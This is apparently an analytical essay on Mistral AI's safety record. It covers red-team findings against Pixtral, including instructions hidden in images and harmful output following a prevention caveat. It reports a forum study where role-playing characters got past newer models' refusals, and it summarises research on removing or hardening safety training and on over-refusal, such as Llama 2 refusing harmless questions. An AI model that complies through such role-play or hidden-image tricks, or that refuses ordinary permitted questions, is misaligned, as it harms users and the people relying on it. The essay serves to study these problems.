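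Like other language models, Shieldstral calculates a raw number, called a logit, for every fragment of text that could come next. A chat model turns all of these numbers into probabilities and uses them to choose a word. Shieldstral needs only two of them, the logits for "yes" and "no", and converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Here "yes" and "no" are the two logits, and e is about 2.718. The score depends only on the gap between the logits. It is 0.5 if they are equal, about 0.88 if "yes" is higher by 2, and about 0.98 if "yes" is higher by 4.

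The developer then picks a cut-off. A homework helper for children might block anything that scores above 0.2, while a tool for crime novelists might block only what scores above 0.9. Shieldstral needs just one pass through the network for each question because it doesn't write out an answer. That should make it far quicker than having a large model reason about every message.

Mistral AI describes the scores as calibrated. If so, about 80 per cent of the items that score 0.8 would break the policy, and a developer could estimate how many mistakes a cut-off will cause. Calibration is hard to achieve when users write their own policies, because it may not hold for a question unlike any in the training data.

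To prepare the model for unfamiliar policies, Mistral put together sets of policies that are easy to confuse, then had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a similar one. To do well on these texts, the classifier has to use the wording of the policy rather than just detect unpleasant subjects.

Shieldstral's design follows Mistral's 2023 argument that developers should set their own limits, although Mistral's moderation service still has eleven fixed categories. Shieldstral can also judge whether an assistant refused a request. That would have been useful in 2023, when Mistral's moderation prompt flagged a large share of safe answers as harmful.

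By Mistral AI's own measurements, Shieldstral matches or beats open classifiers up to seven times its size. The company says it is still working on language coverage and long documents. Mistral 7B at full precision already fills a 16-gigabyte card, so a hobbyist who wanted to run Shieldstral alongside it would need more memory or compressed copies, and would have to care enough about moderation to set it up.

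### The Pixtral tests

Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large are Mistral models that accept images as well as text. On 8 May 2025 Enkrypt AI reported that they were 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text connected with the sexual exploitation of children. They were also 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, according to Enkrypt AI's press release, *Multimodal AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

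Davies (2025) reported in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* that Enkrypt AI had used 500 prompts written for the purpose. Both models answered one prompt about child exploitation with a remark about prevention, then still gave the harmful material.

Enkrypt AI blamed instructions hidden inside image files. Mistral's moderation service at the time classified only text, so it could have checked Pixtral's answers but not the images users uploaded.

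The ratios are hard to interpret because Enkrypt AI's press release gave them without the underlying rates. In a set of 500 prompts, 60 failures by Pixtral and one by another model would give a ratio of 60. That would still be a bad result for Pixtral, but it would not mean that the model failed most of the time. Enkrypt AI also sells protection against the dangers it was reporting. It compared Pixtral with two closed models, so its headline figures do not show whether Pixtral was worse than other open-weight models.

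According to Davies, it reached Pixtral Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral 12B through Mistral, so it did not need a copy on a home computer to get these answers. Neither company's default settings prevented the failures, although both sold access to the models and could see the traffic.

Mistral replied that it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the report in detail. It also said it was partnering with Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to combat child sexual abuse, on red-teaming for this danger. Thorn told Davies that it was not working with Mistral on any red-teaming, though the two were in discussions.

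Mistral joined Thorn's child safety initiative in 2024. In its document *Child abuse prevention*, the company promised to stress-test its models for child safety risks throughout development and to use the findings in training. It also promised to check inputs and outputs for abusive content, release models in phases while watching for abuse, and add a child safety section to its model cards.

These promises are hard to reconcile with Mistral's documentation of October 2025, which still listed both Pixtral models among those "not tuned for safety". Perhaps that description was too broad, and Mistral had trained the models on this one subject. If not, it had still not kept its promise for these models five months after Enkrypt AI's report.

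### Newer models refuse more, except in character

Mistral's more recent models behave differently from Mistral 7B Instruct. In a small study posted on an online forum in 2026, a tester gave several of them 30 harmful requests taken from StrongREJECT, a standard set of 313. Ministral 8B, from December 2025, refused 77 per cent. Mistral Small, from March 2026, and Mistral Medium 3.5, from May, refused 93 to 97 per cent, about the same share as comparable models from other developers.

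Mistral 7B Instruct had fully refused only 23.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real improvement.

The improvement disappeared when the models were asked to role-play. The tester repeated the requests after asking each model to answer as a fictional or historical character, and scored the answers for harm from 0 to 1. Without a character, the two newest models had averaged 0.03 to 0.04. With one, every Mistral model scored between 0.45 and 0.51, while five open models from other developers stayed at about 0.04 on average. Villains raised the Mistral models' scores the most, but even heroes tended to raise them.

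The same trick worked on Mistral's own chatbot, sometimes after a few more attempts, although the tester checked this less thoroughly. Because Mistral runs the chatbot itself, it cannot pass responsibility to an application developer.

With only 30 requests, the difference between 93 and 97 per cent is a single answer. An automatic grader did most of the scoring, and the tester tried only one way of introducing the characters. The comparison models were fairly small, with 8 to 26 billion parameters, so the study does not show how rivals' largest models would have done. These limitations could not easily produce a jump in the harm score from almost zero to about half the maximum. The tester also cited a Microsoft evaluation in which Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 30.5 per cent of requests, which lends some outside support to the result for that model without a character.

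It is not clear what Mistral changed. It may have started safety training, or its training data may simply contain more refusals than before. A developer who tests one of the newer models with a few blunt questions will see it refuse them, and could easily conclude that the model needs no other guardrail.

### What Mistral discloses

Researchers at Stanford University's centre for research on foundation models grade AI companies on how much they reveal, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. For the May 2024 edition, they asked 19 companies to write reports about themselves, and 14 agreed, including Mistral (Stanford CRFM, 2024).

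*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, while Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. Mistral's score may have dropped partly because the company put less effort into reporting. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, and the Stanford team appears to have compiled Mistral's 2025 report from public web pages.

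Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* assessed Mistral Medium 3, whose weights Mistral had not released. It gave the company no points on any of the 20 indicators for training data, or on the nine for risks and what Mistral did to reduce them. The researchers found no published risk evaluation, no mention of outside testers and no threshold at which Mistral would delay a release. Mistral did score for the guardrails and guidance it offers application developers, which fits its view of who is responsible for safety.

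These scores measure only disclosure. Mistral may have run tests that it did not publish, and a company can earn points by disclosing something unflattering. For example, Mistral's terms of service forbid customers to test its products for vulnerabilities. Stanford CRFM awarded three points for this, reasoning that the ban makes it clear that Mistral pays no rewards for finding flaws, has no procedure for reporting them and gives researchers no protection from legal action.

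The ban is hard to reconcile with what Mistral told investors in 2023, that customers could not rely on a model they were unable to inspect. Anyone may still test the models it releases under Apache 2.0. But outsiders could not download Medium 3, so to examine it they had to use Mistral's service and accept its terms.

### The missing safety framework

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Mistral agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises about the most capable models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AI policy database AGORA, requires each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. In it, the company explains how it will test for dangers and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks were due at the next summit, in February 2025, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety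 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. That summit took place in Paris, Mistral's home city.

Mistral missed the deadline. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed that 12 companies had published a framework. Mistral was among six signatories that had not. Cohere, another start-up that competes with much larger American companies, had published one, so a shortage of staff is not much of an excuse.

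Mistral has signed the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. For models that pose systemic risk, the code goes further than the promises made in Seoul. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, explains that companies must manage four dangers by default: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. They must also write a framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. If any of Mistral's models pose systemic risk under the code, regulators may have safety documents from the company that the public has not seen.

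A framework matters more for Mistral's current models than it would have for Mistral 7B. On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters, and called it the best open model for several kinds of business work, including cybersecurity. For the first few weeks, customers could use it only through Mistral's servers, and Mistral planned to release the weights at the end of the month. On 29 October, Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that the company's latest model was available.

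During those three weeks, Mistral could watch how people used the model and correct it while it still controlled every copy. This was closer to the "well-staged" release it had promised investors in 2023 than the release of Mistral 7B was.

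## Whether safety training is worth doing in a model anyone can modify

Defenders of releasing chat models like Mistral 7B Instruct without safety training make two arguments that are partly true, but neither is a good reason to leave the training out of a chat model that anyone can download. They say that it is pointless in an open-weight model, because users can remove it, and harmful, because it makes models refuse too much.

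### Whom removable safety training protects

Anyone with a model's weights can undo its safety training by training it further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers can only hope to make harmful modifications burdensome. A determined criminal may not need to modify anything, because others have already published thousands of models with the safeguards removed. Safety training in Mistral 7B Instruct would barely have hindered such a person, who could also have started from Mistral's base model.

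But somebody has to decide to remove a safeguard or look for a model without one. A suicidal person who opens a chat program gets whatever model it came with, as does a teenager using a homework app or someone who asks a careless question about household chemicals. The answers they get depend on how the model behaves as shipped, and Mistral 7B Instruct often answered questions about suicide and self-harm unsafely.

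Companies that offer another developer's model also tend to keep its default behaviour. Replicate, for example, passed Mistral 7B Instruct's unsafe answers to its customers without blocking them. If Mistral had trained the model to refuse, those customers would have received the refusals without anyone having to add a guardrail.

The argument that safety training is too easily removed is stronger when the removal is accidental. Application developers often fine-tune a model on harmless material, such as company documents, which can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that one well-regarded type of safeguard, added after the main training, quickly stopped working when protected models were trained further on ordinary encyclopedia text. Developers therefore have to test a model again after fine-tuning it. Safety training still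 protects people who use the model unchanged, including most of those who could not add a guardrail themselves.

### What a distressed user needs from a model

Refusing is right when someone asks for a method of suicide, but it can be a poor response to someone who says they are thinking about suicide and asks for nothing dangerous.

In *Risk and Refusal* (2026), Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues gave eight models about 3,250 social media posts that mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a refusal whenever a model declined to engage, including when it only referred the person elsewhere. Depending on the collection of posts, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused 21 to 28 per cent, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.5 to 19 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused 3 to 7 per cent. The other five models seldom refused.

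Models that engaged did not necessarily respond well. A second measure looked for 29 specific faults, such as overlooking the person's distress, giving false information or agreeing with a harmful belief. On posts from a Reddit forum for suicidal people, between 18 and 64 per cent of a model's answers had at least one. (One fault was enough, and another AI model did the grading, so these are not rates of dangerous advice.)

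The researchers then tried telling the model that a post expressed suicidal thoughts, which made it engage more but did not reliably reduce the faults. They also gave it instructions, written with clinicians, to acknowledge what the person had said, ask about immediate safety where necessary, and help them reach other people. These instructions reduced both faults and refusals.

This could lend Mensch some support, since the instructions went into the prompt, where an application developer can put them. But a model's developer could also train it on the answers that such instructions produce, as Meta did with its guardrail prompt for Llama 2. That would also benefit people who run the model at home. Goel and colleagues tested the instructions only as a prompt, so how well such training would work is unknown.

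*Between Help and Harm* (2025) compared how five models handled mental health crises, and Grok 4 Fast, which it describes as "minimally aligned", did worst. On self-harm, 28.3 per cent of Grok's answers received low scores, while 1.7 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-5 nano were inappropriate or harmful. The two models differ in much more than safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. The study also warns about answers that open with a caution and then supply the harmful content, because a person in crisis may take the caution as a sign that the model understands them. Training a model to add warnings is therefore not enough if it still supplies the harmful content.

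### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have been trying to build safeguards that are harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, developers who add safeguards after the main training often report that their methods withstand retraining on thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers test these methods, even the best last only several hundred steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the model's weights.

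A more durable approach is to leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, so that the model never learns them. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, almost the size of Mistral 7B. They left out biology that could help someone make a weapon, and used harmless questions on related topics to measure how much the models knew about it.

They first had another model compile a list of suspicious terms from scientific papers. A simple program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all of these, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version passed some of them to a classifier, which returned the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, and scores on unrelated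 subjects did not fall.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about the missing subject, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is still not a lot, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be the bigger obstacle. The dataset and test questions they used cover only harmless stand-ins, but still cost other researchers over $200,000 to make.

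Filtering has two other weaknesses. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it retrieves with a search tool. Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were not consistently harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to insult someone or attempt a harmful request.

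Filtering would therefore have fixed only some of the problems that Röttger and 404 Media found in Mistral 7B Instruct. It might have made the model worse at explaining how to obtain drug ingredients, but it probably would not have stopped the model from arguing for ethnic cleansing or from using whatever general knowledge it had to try to help a user plan a murder. Those problems call for ordinary safety training, even though people can remove it.

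Two newer studies improved on filtering. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because their models were too small to have much dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Its largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

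They also tested whether a model must know a subject to recognise which questions to refuse. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. Developers can therefore use filtering and refusal training together, at least for factual subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and used some of the removed documents to make the model actively worse at medicine. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. After every 50 ordinary steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one that increased the loss on medical text. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

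ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on the remaining text)

suppression step: new weights = old weights + cη × (gradient of the loss on medical text)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, η is the size of a normal step, and c makes the suppression steps five times larger for most of the models and three times larger for the biggest. They then measured how much further medical training each model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

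| Model size | Documents filtered | Documents filtered, then medical knowledge suppressed after training | Individual tokens filtered | Documents filtered and medical knowledge suppressed during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

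For the largest model, suppression during training multiplied the amount of text needed for retraining by about 20 compared with filtering documents alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Suppressing the same knowledge after training achieved little at any size. But two million tokens is only about 15 or 20 novels' worth of text, so this model would still be easy to retrain. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, which was the closest to the suppressed knowledge of the subjects Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep. If the trend continues in models the size of Mistral 7B, the method could become a serious obstacle to retraining, but they did not test any that large.

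*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found similar benefits from removing viral proteins from the training data of biological models. It ranks strict filtering as the most durable safeguard so far, but still calls protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem. It would be unfair to blame Mistral for not using any of these methods, since none was available in a tested form in 2023, but ordinary safety training was.

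### Llama 2's false refusals

Llama 2 is the best evidence for the complaint that safety training makes models refuse too much. Röttger and colleagues ran the XSTest prompts on its largest chat version, the 70-billion-parameter model. With Meta's original guardrail prompt, it fully refused 38 per cent of the 250 harmless prompts and partly refused another 21.6 per cent. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it treated the question as a request for illegal substances and objected. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about dangerous acts in safe settings, such as video games. Mistral 7B Instruct answered nearly all the harmless prompts when it had no guardrail prompt, which made it much more pleasant to use for questions like these.

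However, the guardrail prompt caused many of Llama 2's false refusals. Without it, the model fully refused 14 per cent of the harmless prompts and partly refused 15.6 per cent. It did not fully comply with any of the 200 unsafe prompts, with or without the guardrail prompt, so the safety training in the weights was enough to prevent full compliance on this test.

Even without the guardrail prompt, Llama 2's safety training caused some odd behaviour. The model would explain how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft but would not help a user beat their partner at checkers, on the grounds that strategies for "beating someone" were inappropriate.

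Mistral AI's example of a false refusal, a question about killing a Linux process (stopping a program on a computer), is better evidence about guardrail prompts than about safety training. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model declined to answer and advised the user to respect the "autonomy and security" of other users' processes. But Llama 2 and Mistral's model were each running with their developer's guardrail prompt, and Mistral AI notes that both answer correctly without one, so Llama 2's safety training alone did not cause the refusal.

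GPT-4's results on XSTest suggest that a developer can avoid most false refusals without making a model unsafe. GPT-4 refused nearly all of the unsafe prompts and fully refused only 16 of the 250 harmless ones. Of those 16, 13 were about the private details of fictional characters, which few people need.

GPT-4 was a more capable model that OpenAI ran on its own servers, so its results do not prove that a 7-billion-parameter model could do as well. But size alone cannot explain Llama 2's false refusals, since the version Röttger and colleagues tested was ten times as large as Mistral 7B. They blame the training data and suggest adding pairs of similar harmless and harmful prompts. The later experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, in which training on explanations of harm caused fewer false refusals than training on stock apologies, also indicates that the choice of examples matters.

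### What a few hundred safety examples cost

Mistral could have done safety training on a much smaller scale than Meta, even if such a young company could not afford a programme with hundreds of testers. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), which came out in the same month as Mistral 7B, showed that training on a few hundred safety examples could make a model much safer.

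Researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, a base model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Like Mistral 7B Instruct, the resulting chat model had learned to be helpful from general examples. It gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions they checked.

The team then trained further versions, adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the 20,000 ordinary ones. They made the safety examples cheaply, starting with harmful questions from a collection published by Anthropic. The model behind ChatGPT rewrote the questions as instructions and wrote safe answers, mostly refusals, and the team reviewed the results by hand. Training ran on two graphics cards.

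Adding 100 examples already made the answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less so. Scores for ordinary ability hardly changed:

| Safety examples added | Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | Everyday physics (PIQA) | Answers preferred to an older OpenAI model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 79.7% | 30.2% |
| 500 | 77.1% | 79.5% | 34.2% |
| 1,000 | 77.2% | 79.3% | 30.8% |
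| 2,000 | 77.1% | 79.3% | 33.0% |

The differences in the last column are small enough to be chance. The real drawback of the safety training was false refusals. With 2,000 safety examples, the model responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. A developer would therefore have to choose the number of safety examples carefully and test the model on harmless questions as well as harmful ones.

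The wording of the examples also mattered. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were still more likely to obey the same request when phrased as a command. Mistral's guardrail prompt was later similarly weak, working far worse on AdvBench's commands than on most tests made up of questions.

Bianchi and colleagues did not claim to have made their models safe. They tested the models with direct requests and expected experts to find ways around the training. They used a separate model to score most of the answers, and did not test Mistral 7B. But they got similar results with a larger Llama and with Falcon 7B, another company's model, so there is little reason to think Mistral 7B would have behaved very differently.

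The study also provides some evidence that Mistral 7B Instruct's occasional refusals came from ChatGPT. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on shared ChatGPT conversations pick up some of its refusals by accident, and they recommend that developers deliberately include safety examples instead. Adding 500 good examples and a few days of testing would have been a modest addition to Mistral's training run, which had already cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

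### Small open models with safety training

Other companies now routinely give small open-weight models safety training. In August 2025, after a delay on safety grounds, OpenAI released gpt-oss in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Before the release, its staff also deliberately retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes, and the company reported the results. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such a test in advance. They also cite OpenAI's finding that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, which is a reason for caution about the more encouraging results from small research models.

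Google's Gemma 3, also from 2025, comes in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google says it filtered harmful content out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues complain that neither Google nor the other large developers who claim to filter their data have explained precisely what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, is about half the size of Mistral 7B. Microsoft reports training it on examples of safe answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. Phi-4-mini refused to engage with more than a fifth of the posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, so a small model can have safety training and still handle distressed people badly. The largest Gemma 3 and the smaller gpt-oss rarely refused to engage with the same posts.

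Safety training in small models can also withstand some pressure. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B and Google's Gemma 4 26B were among the five models that stayed almost harmless on average in the 2026 role-play test that Mistral's newer models failed.

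## Whether small size can justify releasing a model without safety training

A company that could train a small model to refuse harmful requests might still argue that the model is too weak to need it. The argument has three steps:

1. A small model knows less and reasons less well than a large one.
2. It therefore adds little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information.
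3. Safety training is therefore unnecessary.

The argument from small size is somewhat persuasive for dangers such as biological weapons, where a model needs rare knowledge to be of any help. It is much weaker for most of what Röttger and 404 Media found in Mistral 7B Instruct, because a model needs hardly any knowledge to encourage suicide or write propaganda. Even where the risk is small, safety training may be worth doing because it costs little.

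### Who has made this argument

Mistral publicly defended the release without relying on the model's size. When Mensch answered the critics in October 2023, he talked about who is responsible for an application, and Sifted reported nothing from him about size. At launch, Mistral AI presented the model's small size as an achievement that showed what small models can do "with enough conviction", but did not suggest that a small model was safer.

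In May 2024 Mensch made a much broader claim, telling TIME that he saw no risk in open-sourcing models, only benefits. Asked whether a model's capabilities could ever lead him to keep it private, he replied that this would not happen in the foreseeable future. Someone who relies on the size defence would have to answer differently, because that defence implies that a large enough model could be too risky to release.

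The small-size defence would also be hard to make for Mistral's current models. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, Mensch told a French commission of inquiry in 2026 that Mistral's models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. He was not talking about Mistral 7B, which is far weaker.

Meta has used a limited version of the argument. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2, which included models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. According to *Llama 3.2 1B*, the notice on Meta's download page, the company had tested whether larger models would help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Meta reasoned that the results also covered the new models because they were smaller and less capable.

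That is a sensible way to reduce testing, provided the smaller models are less capable. But Meta still safety-trained its small chat models, giving them the same safety measures as Llama 3. It advised developers to pair them with lighter moderation classifiers that would fit on a phone.

Another version appears in a reader's comment on *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, an essay from 2025. The essay judges models by what they can do, whatever their size. It estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. (The essay nevertheless argues that such releases might do more good than harm, because they would help researchers prevent even larger disasters.)

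The commenter replied that outside safety researchers mostly use models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters, and that these would become able to help bioterrorists "a bit later" than the largest models. If so, small size only delays the danger. Another reader added that 70-billion-parameter models can already come close to the best available.

### What a small model lacks

Mistral AI's own measurements partly support the claim that small models are weaker. The company calculated that a Llama 2 model would have to be more than three times as large as Mistral 7B to match it on reasoning and comprehension, but only 1.9 times as large to match it on factual knowledge. Mistral AI thinks the second figure is lower because a model with few parameters has less room to store facts.

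Individual tests show the same difference. Mistral 7B scored 52.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, while the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 34.3. But on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, Mistral 7B scored 69.9 per cent and Llama 2 scored 69.6.

A small model's lack of factual knowledge would greatly hinder someone trying to use it to make a weapon. But this lack is easier to fix than poor reasoning, because a small model that reasons well can use facts from the prompt or a search tool, just as a model trained on filtered data can.

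Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how dangerous capability changes with size. They tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. One test used harmless multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The other used 283 openly dangerous questions to see how often each model complied. They then multiplied the results:

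effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests the model complied with

The smallest model answered about 55 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and the largest about 85 per cent. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would score about 25 per cent. After correcting for guessing, the largest model's score was about twice the smallest's, though it had 400 times as many parameters.

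With their safety training intact, the models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, so their combined scores stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model that complied more often. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95 per cent, and the larger models scored higher because they contained more knowledge.

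In a rough calculation, the smallest model would score about 0.52 at 95 per cent compliance and the largest about 0.81. At 5 per cent compliance, the largest would score 0.04. By this measure, the smallest model is about 12 times as dangerous when it refuses almost nothing as the largest is when it refuses almost everything.

The measure probably overstates what small models can do, since choosing among four answers is much easier than writing instructions that work. Dombrowski and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy. They tested only one other family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which showed the same pattern. Their results still support the size defence on one point, because a malicious user can remove the safeguards from any of these models and would then get more help from a large one.

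Some answers in SimpleSafetyTests also show that a model's limited ability can make it safer. Vidgen and colleagues describe a few answers that complied with a dangerous request but were too poor to help anyone, so the annotators did not count them as unsafe. For example, Flan-T5, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered a request for bomb-making instructions with one vague sentence. Even so, it gave unsafe answers to 37 per cent of the prompts.

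### Unsafe answers did not follow size

If small size made safety training unnecessary, the small models in SimpleSafetyTests should have given few unsafe answers. The table lists, from smallest to largest, the 11 open models that Vidgen and colleagues tested without a guardrail prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Unsafe answers overall | Unsafe answers on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
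| Flan-T5 | 3 billion | 37% | 40% |
| Zephyr alpha | 7 billion | 9% | 10% |
| StableLM | 7 billion | 23% | 20% |
| Zephyr beta | 7 billion | 36% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7 billion | 49% | 55% |
| OASST | 12 billion | 60% | 50% |
| Dolly | 12 billion | 69% | 75% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 24% | 15% |
| Wizard-Mega | 13 billion | 50% | 25% |
| Falcon | 40 billion | 1% | 0% |

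On average, the four models with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 29 per cent of the prompts, and the five with 12 or 13 billion did so for 41 per cent. But results varied so widely within both groups that a developer can predict almost nothing about a particular model's behaviour from its size. Llama 2 had the best results, and Dolly, which is nearly the same size, had the worst.

Training explains the differences much better than size does. Both versions of Zephyr and Mistral 7B Instruct came from the same base model, so they had the same size and basic knowledge, yet the share of their answers that were unsafe ranged from 9 to 49 per cent. Judging by its developer's published account, Llama 2 had the most thorough safety training of any open model at the time.

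Small models can also learn to refuse. In tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, even the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, about a seventh of the size of Mistral 7B, scored low for dangerous capability while its safeguards were in place. They conclude that refusals improve with size, but only about as fast as knowledge does, so the two roughly cancel out.

### What counts as small keeps changing

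A developer that relies on size has to decide where "small" ends, and the answer goes out of date quickly. Mistral AI made this point itself when it launched the model. It listed the smallest models to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Adding Llama 3.2 brings the list to 2024:

| Model | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 2021 | 280 billion |
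| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 2022 | 70 billion |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | July 2023 | 34 billion |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 7 billion |
| Llama 3.2 chat version (Meta) | September 2024 | 3 billion |

The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 63.4 per cent, according to Meta. Its base model scored 58, so it passed the mark only after chat training. In about three years, the size needed to pass the mark had fallen by a factor of almost 90.

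Meta held back the Llama 2 model on the list for lack of red-teaming. Mistral 7B passed the same mark at about a fifth of the size, and Mistral released it without reporting any safety tests. If Meta's model was capable enough to need testing, a smaller parameter count alone could not exempt Mistral's.

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) found the same trend in a much larger collection of models. Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, gathered the average scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks. The model size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks, so the real improvement may have been smaller.

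Lawmakers who set thresholds by computing power rely on a similar assumption. The EU's AI Act, for example, treats 10^25 calculations during training as a sign that a model may pose systemic risk. Mistral 7B's modest training run must have used far fewer.

Lowering such thresholds would not solve the problem, because a limit low enough to stop harmful campaigns would also stop a good deal of legitimate research and business. Puri estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation and voice-cloning fraud, and found that ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls all needed more.

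### Harms that need no expertise

A model's size matters most when a task is difficult or requires unusual knowledge. Helping someone make a biological weapon takes specialist knowledge and the ability to correct laboratory mistakes, and helping with a cyberattack takes an understanding of the target's software. Mistral 7B was probably too weak in 2023 to add much to either danger, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

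Most of the answers that 404 Media reported, such as arguments that ethnic cleansing had benefits or suggestions for bringing back racial segregation, required no rare knowledge. Encouraging someone to harm themselves requires none either, since the danger comes largely from the model agreeing with a person in distress. The smallest model in SimpleSafetyTests had what would be a poor record for a product of any size, giving unsafe answers to 40 per cent of the prompts on suicide and related subjects.

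Fraud and political persuasion require more skill, but small models may have enough. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. The result is not specific to Mistral 7B, and a 7-billion-parameter model from 2025 is likely to be better than one from 2023. Still, it shows that a developer cannot assume a model of this size is harmless.

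Small models also make it easier to produce harmful text in bulk. Mistral AI advertised that its model generated text much faster than large proprietary ones and cost a fraction as much to run. Speed and low cost are as useful for sending thousands of abusive messages as for summarising thousands of documents.

Puri tried to estimate the computing power such campaigns would need by breaking historical cases, such as automated disinformation about Brexit, into pieces of text, images and audio. By this estimate, ten older Nvidia processors, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would have been more than enough for any of the campaigns. However, Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that models with under 30 billion parameters could do the work well enough.

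People can also keep using a small model after others have tried to stop them. Puri thinks that account closures by companies such as OpenAI will push more attackers towards models they can run offline. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and that size therefore affects how well takedown requests work. A data-centre company can switch off a model it hosts on request, but it can't switch off a copy on someone's home computer.

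### "It is already on the internet"

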